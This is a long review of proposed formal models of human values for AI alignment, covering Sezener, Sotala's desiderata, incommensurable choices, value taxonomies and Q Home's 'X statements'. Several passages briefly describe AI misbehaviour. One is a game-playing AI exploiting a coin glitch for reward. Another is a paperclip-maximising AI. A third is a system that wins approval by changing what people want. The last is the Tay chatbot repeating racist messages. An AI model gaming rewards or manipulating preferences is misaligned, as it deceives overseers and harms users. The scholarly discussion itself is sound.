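Sezener (2015), in *Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design*, modelled a person as two programs. The first, which Sezener identified with the person's values, turns observations into rewards. The second chooses actions to maximise the sum of those rewards. A learner searches programs of any kind for the simplest pair that explains the person's recorded observations and actions.

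Sezener made the model this general out of a concern for realism. In a passage that Turchin and Denkenberger quote, Sezener objects that inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes an optimal or nearly optimal agent, a reward function that never changes, and surroundings the agent can fully observe. These assumptions are reasonable for a task like grasping an object. But Sezener considered them unrealistic for high-level human values, and a model that allows any program does not need them.

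Sotala scored the model twice, in 2015 and again in 2016 with a revised list.

| Property | Judgement in 2015 | Judgement in 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Useful for AI safety | Clearly useful if correct, though its equation is incomputable | No separate rating |
| Psychologically realistic | Seems oversimplified, though the one reward could be the combined output of several brain systems | Covers a range of models, some more realistic than others |
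| Testable | Too general for an accurate test | Too general for new predictions |
| Functional | Arguably not, because values stay hidden in a black box | No separate rating |
| Integrated with existing science | Possible in principle, but absent | Possible in principle, but absent |
| Handles inner conflict | Seems to exclude it | Perhaps possible with the right model of the agent |
| Handles changing values | Treats the reward function as essentially fixed | Possible in principle |
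| Handles new cases | No obvious way | No obvious way, unless the learned function happens to generalise as a person would |

Sotala's later scores, from 2016, are milder, although Sezener's paper had not changed. He gave more credit for what an arbitrary program could represent, such as a reward that changes from one year to the next for the same observation. He had also added two properties to the list, and he credited the model with both because it allows for great variation between individuals and can in principle represent any value that a computer can represent.

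The model gets all of this credit because it excludes nothing, which is also why nobody can test it. A program that rewards Ana for helping neighbours fits the framework, and so does one that rewards her on days whose names contain the letter T. Sotala noted that the framework ranks reward programs only by simplicity, which may not lead the search to plausible values. Armstrong and Mindermann later made a much stronger case against relying on simplicity. Turchin and Denkenberger add that the model treats behaviour as the only evidence of what someone values, so unconscious habits count in the same way as deliberate choices.

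### Values as feelings attached to concepts

Sotala's own definition starts from a distinction in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. A reward is what the agent receives in a situation. The value of a situation is the total reward that the agent can expect from then on. In standard notation, the value of a state *s* is

V(*s*) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

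where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E stands for the expected total, and γ discounts later rewards as before. Suppose dinner with friends gives Ana a reward of 10. An invitation gives her nothing in itself but leads to dinner nine times in ten. If γ is 0.9, the invitation has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 × 10, or 8.1, and an agent that learns this will seek out invitations.

Sotala suggested that the brain forms useful concepts by grouping together situations that lead to similar rewards. If situations that Ana thinks of as friendship, such as dinners with friends, have often been rewarding, the concept itself comes to feel good, and she values friendship for its own sake. Psychologists call this kind of positive or negative feeling affect. Sotala defined human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function by carrying affect, which varies with context.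 Friendship would still appeal to Ana if the dinners stopped, whereas a bus pass, which has only instrumental value to her, would lose its appeal if it no longer worked.

The evidence Sotala cites is suggestive. In a representative survey of American adults, people's feelings about nuclear power predicted whether they supported it, independently of their general worldview. Affect also changes with a creature's condition, as the definition requires. Rats usually dislike intensely salty water, but they start to want and like it when they lack salt. Affect also spreads, so someone who fears snakes may turn down trips to the zoo, then grow anxious about any occasion on which a friend might suggest one. A reinforcement learner similarly passes the value of a state back to the states that lead to it.

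These findings fit Sotala's definition, but they also fit the weaker claim that feelings influence choices, which few people would deny. *Values, Valence, and Alignment* offers some outside support by quoting a passage according to which many scientists believe that valence, the pleasant or unpleasant side of affect, provides a common currency for comparing very different options. Whether all values are comparable is a separate question, though according to the same passage, a person's intentions can cut this kind of reasoning short.

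A value learner based on the definition would first learn what a person finds rewarding, such as food, company or a sense of competence. It would then map the person's concepts and the affect attached to each, and use the map to rank outcomes. For an unfamiliar outcome, it would estimate how rewarding the person would find living with it. The map would also restrict the learner's methods, so the learner could not rewrite someone's brain to make them easier to please unless the person's present values approved.

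### Where the definition gains and where it stays vague

The clearest gain from Sotala's definition is its account of what values do: they summarise past rewards and guide choice through feeling. His 2016 list has no separate entry for this account. The definition also explains why values change, since the brain keeps updating its value function. *New paper*, a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that people's preferences can be expected to shift when they find new ways to reach rewarding states. The definition allows for differences between people too, because any concept can become a value for someone who has found it rewarding.

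Sotala's procedure handles the landowner case fairly well. The farmers' concept of their land would carry positive affect because of the rewards it brings them, perhaps quiet nights and a living from chickens. A learner that had identified those rewards could work out that low flights threaten them and high ones don't. But the procedure depends on predicting how rewarding a person would find a new situation, which is a large part of what the learner was supposed to find out.

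Sotala's framework can represent an unwilling addict's wish to quit as bad feelings about being a drug user, or good feelings about stopping. But he admitted that it doesn't fully explain why people act against such wishes. He suggested adding separate mental modules for short-term and long-term reward. In addiction, the short-term module would overpower the long-term one.

The distinction between wanting and liking might also help. The two involve different brain processes, and some interventions suppress one without affecting the other. Sotala chose to focus on liking, because something a person wants but does not like may be only a compulsion. He called this choice a preliminary conjecture. It suits the case of an addict who no longer enjoys the drug, but is much less helpful for one who enjoys it every time and still wishes to stop.

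Sotala acknowledged that his framework was not yet specific enough to make new predictions, so it failed on testability, as Sezener's had. It also had trouble with realism. Some psychologists hold that moral judgement combines emotional and less emotional processes, and they correctly predicted that less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian judgements in moral dilemmas. Sotala conceded that his framework would not have predicted this. The failure may not breach his minimum standard, which concerns typical test subjects, but a value learner is supposed to work for unusual people too.

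Used as a filter, the list would reject most of the candidates in this report. A utility function inferred from a person's choices doesn't account for inner conflict or change, and a ranked list of rules doesn't explain why people break rules they accept. Schwartz's taxonomy has empirical support, but it doesn't predict what anyone will do. Sezener's and Sotala's models fail on testability. Agreed norms and moral graphs represent what people accept or consider wise, and a norm isn't defective just because people sometimes break it. The list is more useful for scoring models meant to describe a person.

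### Copying people's errors

A machine that acts on a realistic model of people may reproduce their prejudices. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter conversations. Some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, Tay replied in kind, and Microsoft immediately ended the experiment. Learning only from unbiased people isn't practical, because many biases are unconscious. Kim and colleagues cite research in which professional ethicists' moral intuitions were as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as anyone else's.

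The usual reply is that describing an error doesn't commit anyone to repeating it, just as a doctor's model of a patient includes the disease. A learner that left out people's errors would do worse, because it would treat every lapse as a sign of what they want, as the simplest reading of the three-year-olds does. Sotala's requirement that a model represent desires about desires also offers some protection. Many people who show unconscious prejudice are committed to treating others fairly, so they resemble the unwilling addict. A model that included both levels of desire could represent the conflict and give the commitment more weight.

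This reply fails for someone who is content to be prejudiced. In Sotala's framework any concept can be a value, including a group that the person enjoys despising, and nothing in the person's mind marks that value as an error. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that, in models of the mind generally, researchers rather arbitrarily call some parts of a mental process values, which an AI system should preserve, and others biases, which it may freely change. Psychologists can explain how a contented bigot's mind works, but someone still has to decide which parts of it should guide an AI system.

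### From what people value to what they ought to value

Kim and colleagues consider this a problem of logic. Like Armstrong and Mindermann, they rely on the gap between "is" and "ought", and they use the philosopher Daniel Singer's version of it. People behave in racist ways, but it doesn't follow that they ought to. Without a further premise, an accurate model of what people value therefore can't establish what they ought to value or what a machine ought to do.

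One way to close the gap is to add the premise that machines ought to have our values no matter what. Kim and colleagues accept that this makes the argument valid, but ask what could justify the premise. Further facts about people's values could not justify it, because the same gap would open again.

One proposal takes ethical principles from moral philosophy and uses observation only to check the facts on which the principles depend. One of its principles requires that a person's reasons for an action still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. For example, someone might steal a watch from an open display because they want it and expect to get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would install security and the thief could no longer expect to get away with it, so the theft fails the test. A survey of shop owners could check whether they would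 respond this way.

Another example is a self-driving car joining a busy road. In some parts of the world, drivers expect others to pull out without waiting for a gap, and they make room. Elsewhere they don't, and pulling out could cause an accident. The car should follow the same principle everywhere, which is to do what can reasonably be expected to produce the most overall benefit. Which action satisfies this principle depends on what local drivers consider acceptable.

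The objection succeeds against anyone who presents a psychological model as a complete account of what people ought to value. It doesn't clearly apply to Sotala's list, which is mostly descriptive. A designer who uses such a model as an alignment target does need an ethical premise, but it can be far more modest than requiring an AI to copy our values no matter what. For example, the premise might be that an assistant ought to help users with their own aims as long as this harms nobody else. That premise needs a defense, but so do the particular principles that Kim and colleagues chose, which they say they don't attempt to defend.

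This approach also leaves a lot of work for psychologists. If drivers said in a survey that they always make room, but rarely did, a car that relied on their answers would cause accidents.

### Letting the learner find the structure

Charlie Steiner raised a different doubt in a comment on *Desiderata for a model of human values*. He argued that an AI system must model human behaviour to learn human values properly, because it has to deal with context, bias and moral error. To model behaviour well, it will need a model of more or less the whole world. People could then let the system discover the structure of human values for itself and specify which parts of its model are the values, perhaps by giving it rewards or explaining the concept in ordinary language. If he is right, researchers don't need a definition like Sotala's before they start. Steiner also mentioned an alternative closer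 to Sotala's approach, in which designers begin with a small "seed" model of values and the system's model of the world grows around it.

The main reply is that people could not check what such a system had found. Worley (2020) argued in *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* that checking would take an understanding of the structure of values that nobody has. Worley's best guess was that values are valence, which is close to Sotala's definition. Steiner answered that what matters is a trustworthy process, and that research on the structure of values is useful but not decisive. He accepted that the brain may well rate its options on a single scale, but denied that this rating is what people mean by their values. Words such as "taste" and "intention" describe people at a higher level than the brain's internal signals. This is less of a problem for Sotala, who attaches affect to concepts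 such as friendship.

Rohin Shah doubted that anyone needs to understand human values before building a safe system. He wrote that he and his friends are all confused about these values, but that he would expect a superintelligent system that resembled his friends to be broadly fine. Worley replied that friends are safe partly because they have little power, and that small differences between their values and his could do great harm if they became far more capable. Shah thought Worley had asserted this more than argued for it, and neither had a test that could settle the matter.

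Steiner's approach looks more practical now that large language models learn so much about people from text, but Sotala's list is still useful. A system's model of the world will contain many things that resemble a person's values, including what the person says, what they crave and what their neighbours approve of. Most of these will usually agree, so designers need cases where they conflict to find out which one they have picked. The unwilling addict is a good case to start with, because if the chosen component leads the system to recommend another dose, it probably represents the craving.

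## Expressive range

A model can't match a person's values if it can't represent them. A formalism is a family of models that share a structure, such as utility functions or ranked lists of rules, and some values fit one formalism but not another. To meet the criterion of expressive range, a formalism must express the distinctions that people draw when they value and choose. It can express a distinction between two people's values if it contains one model that fits the first person and a different one that fits the second. Utility functions can't express the simple distinction between options that are equally good and options that a person can't rank.

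### Two careers

Suppose Ana is choosing between a career in law and one in graphic design. Law pays better and design is more creative. She knows what both would be like, but she doesn't think either is better overall. Then a law firm raises its offer to her by £500 a year. Ana would rather have the law job with the raise than without it, but she still doesn't think it is better than design.

Suppose a career in law is neither better nor worse than another career, and a small raise in the law salary doesn't make law the better choice. The two careers weren't equally good before the raise, because if they had been, the raise would have made law better. Philosophers call this the small-improvement test. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses it to show that two options are incommensurable, which means that neither is better and they are not equally good.

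Ana's case violates an assumption called completeness. According to this assumption, for any two options, either one is better than the other or they are equally good. Every utility function satisfies completeness, because any two numbers are either equal or one is higher. If *u* is Ana's utility function, then

u(law) = u(design)

u(law with raise) > u(law)

and therefore u(law with raise) > u(design), which is false of Ana. Different numbers wouldn't help, because the argument uses only their order.

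Adding a margin to single numbers, so that Ana prefers an option only if its number is higher by more than 1, fits her preferences so far but fails once both jobs can improve. Giving law 0, design 0.6 and law with the raise 1.2 fits the preferences so far. Now suppose the design studio also improves its offer, and Ana prefers the new offer to the old one but still can't rank any law job against any design job. Each improved job's number must exceed the original's by more than 1, so the two gaps add up to more than 2. That sum also equals the improved law job's lead over the original design job plus the improved design job's lead over the original law job. At least one of those leads is therefore greater than 1, which implies a preference between the careers that Ana doesn't have.

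### Ways to represent the gap

The simplest remedy is a partial order, a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. Ana's would put the law career with the raise above the one without it, and the improved design career above the original, but would not rank either law option against either design option. A partial order that only lists comparisons is not much use for new options, because someone has to add each one by hand.

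A model with several dimensions can do better. In the invented scores below, pay and creativity are scored separately, and the last two columns combine them with different weights.

| Career | Pay | Creativity | Total with 40% weight on pay | Total with 60% weight on pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 9 | 4 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Law with raise | 9.5 | 4 | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| Design | 5 | 8 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
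| Telesales | 5.5 | 1 | 2.8 | 3.7 |

Under one rule, an option is better only if it is at least as good on both dimensions and better on one. This ranks law with the raise above law and leaves both unranked against design, as it should. But it also leaves telesales unranked against design, because telesales pays slightly more. Wang's more extreme example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. The rule can't rank these because each is better on some dimension, even though preventing the Holocaust is clearly the better option.

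A set of utility functions avoids this. Suppose Ana considers any weight on pay between 40% and 60% reasonable, and one option counts as better only if every weight in that range favours it. Design is then better than telesales, while law and design remain unranked, with or without the raise. All the weights would favour the law job only if its pay score rose above 11. Wang proposes building AI agents this way, with several reward models that must all agree. The idea comes from the philosophers Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare a person facing such a choice to a jury whose members rank the options differently.

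This looks like Dewey's pool of utility functions, but the two treat Ana's choice differently. If Dewey's learner gives the 40% and 60% functions a probability of one half each, law and design both average 6.5, and law with the raise averages 6.75. The learner therefore recommends law as soon as the firm offers the raise. That would be right if one of the weights were Ana's true weight and the learner didn't know which. A minority of philosophers hold that in all hard choices, people who can't rank two options just don't know which is better. Wang disagrees, because full information about both futures might still leave someone unable to rank them. Ana's case suggests the same, though it can't refute a philosopher who thinks she is mistaken about her own preferences.

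Wang argues that no precise weighting of, for example, efficiency against fairness is correct, but a set of functions with different weights still needs precise limits on those weights. If 40% is a reasonable weight on pay, it is hard to see why 39.9% is not. Still, a small error in a limit matters only when two options are close to the point at which the weights start to disagree. A single weighting gives a definite ranking in every hard choice, whether or not one is justified.

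Researchers already keep dimensions separate in some serious decisions. Wang describes work by Bertsimas and colleagues on how far a donated liver should travel before doctors offer it to a patient. Bertsimas's team simulated hundreds of policies and recorded deaths, transport distance and differences in access between regions. They could then discard any policy that did worse than another on every measure, and they left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

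### The case against preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences represent human values poorly even before anyone turns them into numbers. They call pairs like Ana's two careers preferential gaps. Their own example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They also cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences.

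The standard defence of completeness is that people with incomplete preferences can be exploited. Suppose Ana has accepted the law job with the raise. Someone offers her the design job instead, and she switches because she has no preference against it. Then they offer her the law job without the raise, and she switches again. She has now lost £500 a year through two exchanges she had no reason to refuse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that Ana can protect herself by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down, which would rule out the second exchange. This rule requires her to remember her earlier choices, but not to rank law against design.

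Another limitation of reward functions is that they usually score only the current state of the world, so the state has to include everything that matters. If the state is just "Ana is at work on Saturday", it gets the same reward whether or not she promised to help her neighbour that day. A designer can add the promise to the state, but has to think of it in advance.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' deeper objection is that a preference contains no reasons. It only ranks one option above another, and researchers interpret it as a tendency to choose, a liking or a considered judgement. Without the reasons, a model can't predict which new options someone would endorse, as in the landowner case. The reasons are also sometimes hard to write down as measurable features. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, someone has to work out what the person being helped was trying to do and whether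 the action made that easier.

Their alternative divides a decision into three stages, which they call evaluate, commensurate and decide. In Ana's case, separate procedures would first assess each career for creativity, security and so on. The next stage would combine these assessments where possible, ranking telesales last and leaving law and design unranked. The last stage would use this incomplete ranking to choose an action. Unlike a utility function, the model would record which values Ana had traded off and where she could not.

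An AI system that ignored the gap could give Ana bad advice. It might also steer her towards law before she had formed any preference, then treat her eventual choice as proof that it was right. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the related point that a system judged by expressed preferences can succeed by changing what people want. However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a utility function can be adequate for a narrow task in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another.

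They conclude that AI systems should follow the norms appropriate to their social roles, such as the role of an assistant. Wang objects that hard choices would remain because norms also conflict. An assistant whose role requires it to be both kind and frank may face a case in which neither the kind response nor the frank one is better. This is a fair objection to anyone who hoped norms would remove the gaps, though the three-stage model was designed to keep them.

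### Chang's fourth relation

In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang goes further and distinguishes two kinds of gap. Some options can't be compared at all. Others are "on a par", meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Typically, each is better in some respects, and they differ greatly in kind but are similar in overall value. Chang reserves the term "hard choices" for choices between options on a par.

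According to Chang, the relation between two options always permits tossing a coin when they are incomparable or when the chooser is uncertain which is better, but never when they are on a par. A partial order can't express this practical difference between incomparability and parity, because it leaves both kinds of pair unranked. Wang thinks a coin is perfectly appropriate for some hard choices, such as whether to go on holiday to Lisbon or Barcelona. Chang could answer that the coin is acceptable there because the choice isn't worth deliberating over, which is a reason from outside the options. If so, they may disagree only about why the coin is acceptable.

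*Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, reports Ruth Chang's argument that AI design rests on two mistaken assumptions about human values, which more data and computing power may not correct. *The Parity Model*, a page from Oxford's Faculty of Law, says that she rejects the "trichotomy assumption" that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another, and that she objects to systems that approximate human values from surface-level data. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with Cherwell, she says that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts their value.

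Chang proposes building systems that recognise hard choices and refer them to people. A hiring system, for instance, would rank most candidates itself. If two were on a par, perhaps because one was more productive and the other a better colleague, it would alert the hiring committee. The committee would then decide what mattered most in this case, which Chang calls making a commitment, and that decision would also adjust how the system ranked later candidates. The project is at an early stage, with one year of funding and simplified models. The team is also developing an app that uses language models to help people with their own hard choices.

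Wang complains that Chang doesn't explain why machines need to recognise hard choices when nobody required this of older software, and that she offers no constructive proposal. Wang's own observation that AI agents have wider tasks and less supervision than older software partly answers the first complaint. The second seems too harsh now that Chang's team is building a proposal. Speed is a more serious problem, because a self-driving car that returned control to its passenger at every hard choice would be dangerous. Some systems therefore need a forced ranking, even if it distorts people's values.

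Teaching a system which choices are hard may also be difficult. Someone who picks Lisbon may prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have formed a preference by thinking it over. The choice looks the same in all three cases. Asking people would help only if they could tell a hard choice from indifference or uncertainty, and Wang doubts that most could without training. A formalism can therefore express a distinction that doesn't show up in the available data.

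### The reply from richer outcomes

Defenders of utility functions can reply that critics describe outcomes in too little detail. An outcome can be Ana's whole life, including her promises, her reasons and the jobs she turned down, rather than just "Ana is a lawyer". A utility function over outcomes this detailed can give the same law job different numbers depending on what Ana gave up for it, so it can fit any sequence of choices she makes.

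Defining utility over whole histories answers the complaint about promises, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that such functions can express much more than ordinary reward functions. But these functions still can't distinguish options that are equally good from options that can't be ranked, because they give every history a number, and any two numbers are either equal or ordered. The function can reproduce Ana's choice without representing the fact that she couldn't rank the options.

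The extra range also makes the model much harder to test. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A utility function that assigns 1 to this sequence of purchases and 0 to every other fits the behavior as well as one that gives apples more utility than oranges. The reward function that gave Ana 1 for whatever she did works the same way. No observation could count against such a formalism unless someone restricted which functions it allowed.

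A function that records only the purchases people have made would give little guidance, because it gives every purchase at a new shop the same score of 0. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a complete list of comparisons between possible histories would take up an enormous amount of space, and that many utility functions would take far too long to maximise. They conclude that utility functions are useful in practice because engineers keep them compact, and that any replacement should be compact too. This also counts against their own position, since a partial order over whole histories would be just as unwieldy.

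### Values with a checkable meaning

Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, try to combine wide range with precision. Two of their seven guiding principles make the model precise by requiring a formal language and a basis for data structures and algorithms. Three more tie it to established concepts in AI, findings in social psychology and examples from the researchers' own applications. The last two keep it general by making it independent of any one implementation or psychological theory of values.

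Osman and d'Inverno compared ten definitions of "value" from the research literature and kept what most of them share. In their account, values guide behaviour by marking which actions or outcomes are desirable for a person or a group. They take no position on whether values are beliefs, principles or convictions. They chose not to adopt Schwartz's list of universal values, because new technologies and new communities can give rise to new values. The firefighters they worked with in Costa Rica, for example, had very different values from those in Catalonia.

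The central structure is a taxonomy of values, which covers how values relate, how important each is and what each means. An abstract value such as fairness is defined in each setting by a property that a computer can check. In an app for a mutual-aid group, fairness might mean that nobody asks for more help than they volunteer. A group that supports older people would need a different property, because many of its members need help but can't volunteer. There, fairness might mean that the volunteers share the work evenly.

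Osman and d'Inverno define behaviour as aligned with a value if it brings about a state of the world that respects, upholds or promotes the value. A property can hold to a greater or lesser degree, so alignment can too. Suppose a group has six older members, who each ask for two hours of help a week, and four volunteers, who each give three hours. Under the first meaning of fairness, only the four volunteers comply, so a simple measure of alignment is 4 out of 10, or 0.4. Under the second, the volunteers share the work equally, so the measure is 1. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so the difference in scores comes entirely from what the group means by fairness.

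A model can include reliability as a second value, with a score of 0.7 if seven visits in ten happen on time. If fairness has a weight of 0.6 and reliability 0.4, the weighted average is 0.88 with the second meaning of fairness and 0.52 with the first. The numbers and the averaging rule are only illustrations. A weighted average also restores completeness, because it ranks any two ways of running the group. Designers who want to preserve hard choices have to report the scores separately or use more than one weighting.

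Requiring a checkable property makes mistakes easier to find. If two volunteers each work three hours but one always gets the night visits, members can object that the property misses part of what they mean by fairness, and propose a better one. Osman and d'Inverno are working with doctors at the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona to apply the model to four values from medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. Autonomy will be a demanding test because it is hard to tell from a patient's record whether their consent was free.

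Osman and d'Inverno's model is neutral about which values it admits, so a criminal gang could enter loyalty as a value and define it as never talking to the police. The definition would be precise, a computer could check it, and the guiding principles would not exclude it. This neutrality is reasonable for describing what the gang values, but an alignment target needs some further restriction.

### Restricting what counts as a value

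*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes such restrictions for "thick models of value", which represent values along with some of their structure, such as the reasons for them and their social meaning. These models should distinguish values from other influences on choice, represent shared values and norms, and help people apply their values in new situations.

Even complete preferences don't show why a person holds them, and the first aim addresses this weakness. Someone may put their career before their relationships out of ambition or because of pressure from others, and the preference is the same either way. Economists have tried to correct for this by ignoring choices made in certain conditions, such as addiction, or by asking what people would prefer with full information. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone must still decide which choices to ignore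 and what counts as full information, and preferences alone can't settle either question.

They have a similar complaint about plain text, which developers often use to give AI systems principles. Suppose developers instruct a system to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help the student pass, refusing would help them learn, and explaining the ideas might do some of both. The instruction doesn't determine which kind of help matters. People can also write slogans as easily as values. Someone who contributes "Family Values" may be expressing a considered view about children's welfare or just showing which side they are on.

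Edelman and colleagues describe four ways to restrict what counts as a value or norm.

1. Limit what values can be about or how people state them. One version accepts only criteria that are part of living well, so it would exclude acquiring wealth as a mere means to something else.
2. Require a connection to real practices. A rule would count as a group's norm only if the group accepted it or used it to cooperate, for example.
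3. Test values and norms for a basic kind of fitness. Honesty might pass because it proves useful to many people in many settings, and a norm might pass if people could justify it to one another.
4. Require an improvement on an existing value or norm. When honesty conflicts with tact, respect for the other person might count as an improvement because it explains when each should come first.

The restrictions can give different results for the same case. The gang's rule of silence passes the second restriction, because members follow it and it helps them cooperate. It probably fails the third, since the gang could hardly justify it to its victims. The contented bigot's enjoyment of despising a group might pass a loose version of the first if he sincerely considers it part of a good life, but it would fail a test of mutual justification. Combining restrictions therefore excludes more than any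 one of them alone.

Edelman and colleagues compare their approach to a grammar, which limits the form of sentences but not their content. The comparison suits the first restriction better than the third. Testing whether people can justify a norm to one another rests on a substantive moral view, which someone who thinks that some people's interests don't count will reject. A strict test can also exclude too much. For example, a test that favours values useful in many settings might exclude a way of honouring one's ancestors that matters only within one community. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that work on thick models is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. The most developed example they describe is the moral graph, which filters out slogans and merely instrumental criteria.

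### Too poor or too permissive

A formalism that can't express enough misrepresents people's values. Wang describes how self-driving cars commonly choose a path by adding up weighted scores for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers adjust the weights until the car performs well in test scenarios. In close cases, the weights also determine how risk is distributed between road users, though nobody claims that the resulting distribution is defensible.

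A formalism that is too permissive can represent every value, but it can represent cravings, slogans and accidents just as easily, so a good fit is no evidence that a model has captured what someone cares about. Designers can check whether a formalism is too limited or too permissive with two short lists. The first contains pairs of people who need different models, such as Ana and someone for whom law and design are exactly equal. The second contains things that no model should count as values, such as the unwilling addict's craving.

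Ordinary utility and reward functions fail the first list. So does a strictly ranked list of rules that covers both pay and creativity. If pay ranks first, an extra £1 outweighs any amount of creativity, so Ana's choice would not be difficult. Schwartz's taxonomy also fails, because without weights it can't distinguish Ana from someone who finds the choice easy. Sezener's framework allows any program, so it does well on the first list but fails the second. Sets of utility functions can represent Ana's gap, but a designer could include a craving as one of the dimensions, so these sets need a restriction like the one Edelman and colleagues propose.

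How expressive a model of values should be depends on the job. A route planner that weighs travel time against fuel use probably needs only one number per route, and a more expressive model would only slow it down. A system that gives career advice needs at least a way to leave two options unranked and some record of why each appeals to the person choosing.

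## Overlapping justifications

A model that records reasons has overlapping justifications when several sets of premises each support the same verdict. Suppose a model's only reason for Ana to help her neighbour carry a wardrobe is that she promised. If he releases her from the promise, the model no longer supports helping, even if he still can't carry the wardrobe by himself. A model that also includes his need, and the help he gave Ana last year, still supports helping.

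Q Home, a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, informally proposed in 2022 that a good model of values should supply a great many overlapping reasons. Two researchers who discussed the proposal with Q Home found its central idea too vague to assess. Overlap is easier to define precisely than the rest of the proposal, and a designer can look for it in a model's structure without interpreting anyone's behaviour.

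### X statements and the paperclip case

Q Home divided the statements that could describe values to an AI system into three types. Goal statements, such as "not killing the human is a part of my goal", belong to utility functions. A system acquires value statements, such as "life is valuable", through value learning. "X statements" hold outside ethics but can carry ethical content. For example, "avoid steps you can't undo" is good advice for deleting files or pruning a tree, and it also counts against killing.

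Q Home counts an X statement as true if it is true for humans, so people still have to supply the ethical content through feedback. Q Home claimed that this would be easier than teaching values directly, because X statements are more specific than moral ones and there are more of them. Q Home suggested ten for every moral statement but admitted that the number was arbitrary.

The main example adapts a familiar thought experiment, in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up everything in the world to make them. Someone asks an AI for paperclips. Would it turn that person into paperclips, and if not, why not? A goal statement answers that sparing the person is part of the goal. A moral statement answers that life, autonomy or consent is valuable, which leaves the system to work out what those words cover. Q Home offered six X statements instead, which in paraphrase are:

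1. Killing the person gives them less than they asked for.
2. Destroying the reason for a task often makes the task meaningless.
3. In many economies, objects can't be worth more than lives.
4. This isn't the type of task in which killing is an option.
5. Humans use paperclips, so killing humans destroys the paperclips' value.
6. It is often right to avoid states from which there is no return.

Q Home took the last one from work on impact measures, which penalise an AI system for changing the world too much.

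Q Home hoped that an AI could learn such statements in simple settings before it knew anything about ethics. In one example, an AI needs 100 points in a video game with five coins, which reappear a while after the AI collects them. It finds a glitch that makes one coin reappear very fast, and its trainers punish it for using the glitch. It concludes that it shouldn't get all its reward from one coin. When it later discovers how to change what coins are worth, it doesn't set one coin's value to 100, because that would probably be the same mistake. Valuing paperclips above everything else in the universe would be a similar mistake on a larger scale.

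In a separate discussion, Q Home spoke with Tan Zhi-Xuan, who was posting as xuan and was later the lead author of *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Q Home suggested that describing values as statements about systems might offer benefits including derivability and "dense" justifications, such as a very large number of overlapping reasons not to turn the world into paperclips. Q Home added that naming a desirable property might help researchers formalise values, because it "can restrict the space of possible formal models".

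This is a good reason to look for selection criteria in general, since Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour and simplicity don't narrow the space enough. It isn't yet a reason to choose overlap, because an arbitrary criterion would narrow the space too. Justifying overlap would require showing that models with overlapping justifications are more likely to be right, or at least safer when they are wrong.

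### "What is X, even?"

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, questioned Q Home at length in the comments on *Can Reward Economics Solve AI Alignment* (2022). The post compares human values to a system of trade in which everything has a sensible price. An AI that killed everyone to get dollars would gain nothing, because the dollars would then be worthless. The post suggests that an AI should think about paperclips the same way.

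Demski saw little difference between giving everything a price and giving everything a utility. He also pointed out that a "proper" price seems to mean the value to humans, so an AI would need to understand human values before it could check any price. Q Home replied that the AI only needs to reject prices that would break the system, and compared it to a traveller who respects law in general, and so looks up and obeys a foreign country's laws without having known them beforehand.

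Demski's main complaint was that Q Home had never defined the central notion. He separated three questions: how to get X, what X is good for, and "what is X, even?" Q Home had mostly answered the second, and Demski thought that answer was already full enough. If someone claims to know a quick way to make a billion dollars, he wrote, the interesting question is how, not why the money would be useful.

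Q Home answered that people don't need a definition to believe X statements exist, just as they believe values exist even though they can't formalise them. *The Method of Statements*, which Q Home posted that November, turns this into a general rule that a statement counts as existing even if nobody can formalise it. The rule is harmless for brainstorming, but it doesn't help with choosing a model, because a designer who can't tell whether a sentence is an X statement can't count how many a model contains.

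The other objection was about feedback. Q Home's examples kept using phrases like "is likely to be bad", and Demski found it hard to see how a system could learn good and bad from observation alone. He argued that it might learn regularities that nothing can violate, such as the laws of physics, which would forbid no action. Or it might learn regularities that do restrict its actions, but for the wrong reasons. A system that learned from its own early behaviour could mistake a silly pattern for a rule and then confirm the rule by following it. Q Home asked whether he meant something like an AI that destroys some paintings and concludes that one may destroy paintings for no reason.

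Q Home conceded that the system needs human feedback, and said that X statements narrow the gap between "is" and "ought" but don't close it. This brings the proposal close to ordinary value learning, which is how Demski had read the coin example. He thought the AI would have many hypotheses about what is good, and punishment would teach it to avoid anything that looks like a glitch. Q Home objected that "avoid glitches" is a poor lesson because it doesn't translate into human ethics, and because what looks like a glitch will change as the system becomes more intelligent. This is a fair point about which hypotheses a learner should prefer, but it doesn't explain how to make a learner prefer them.

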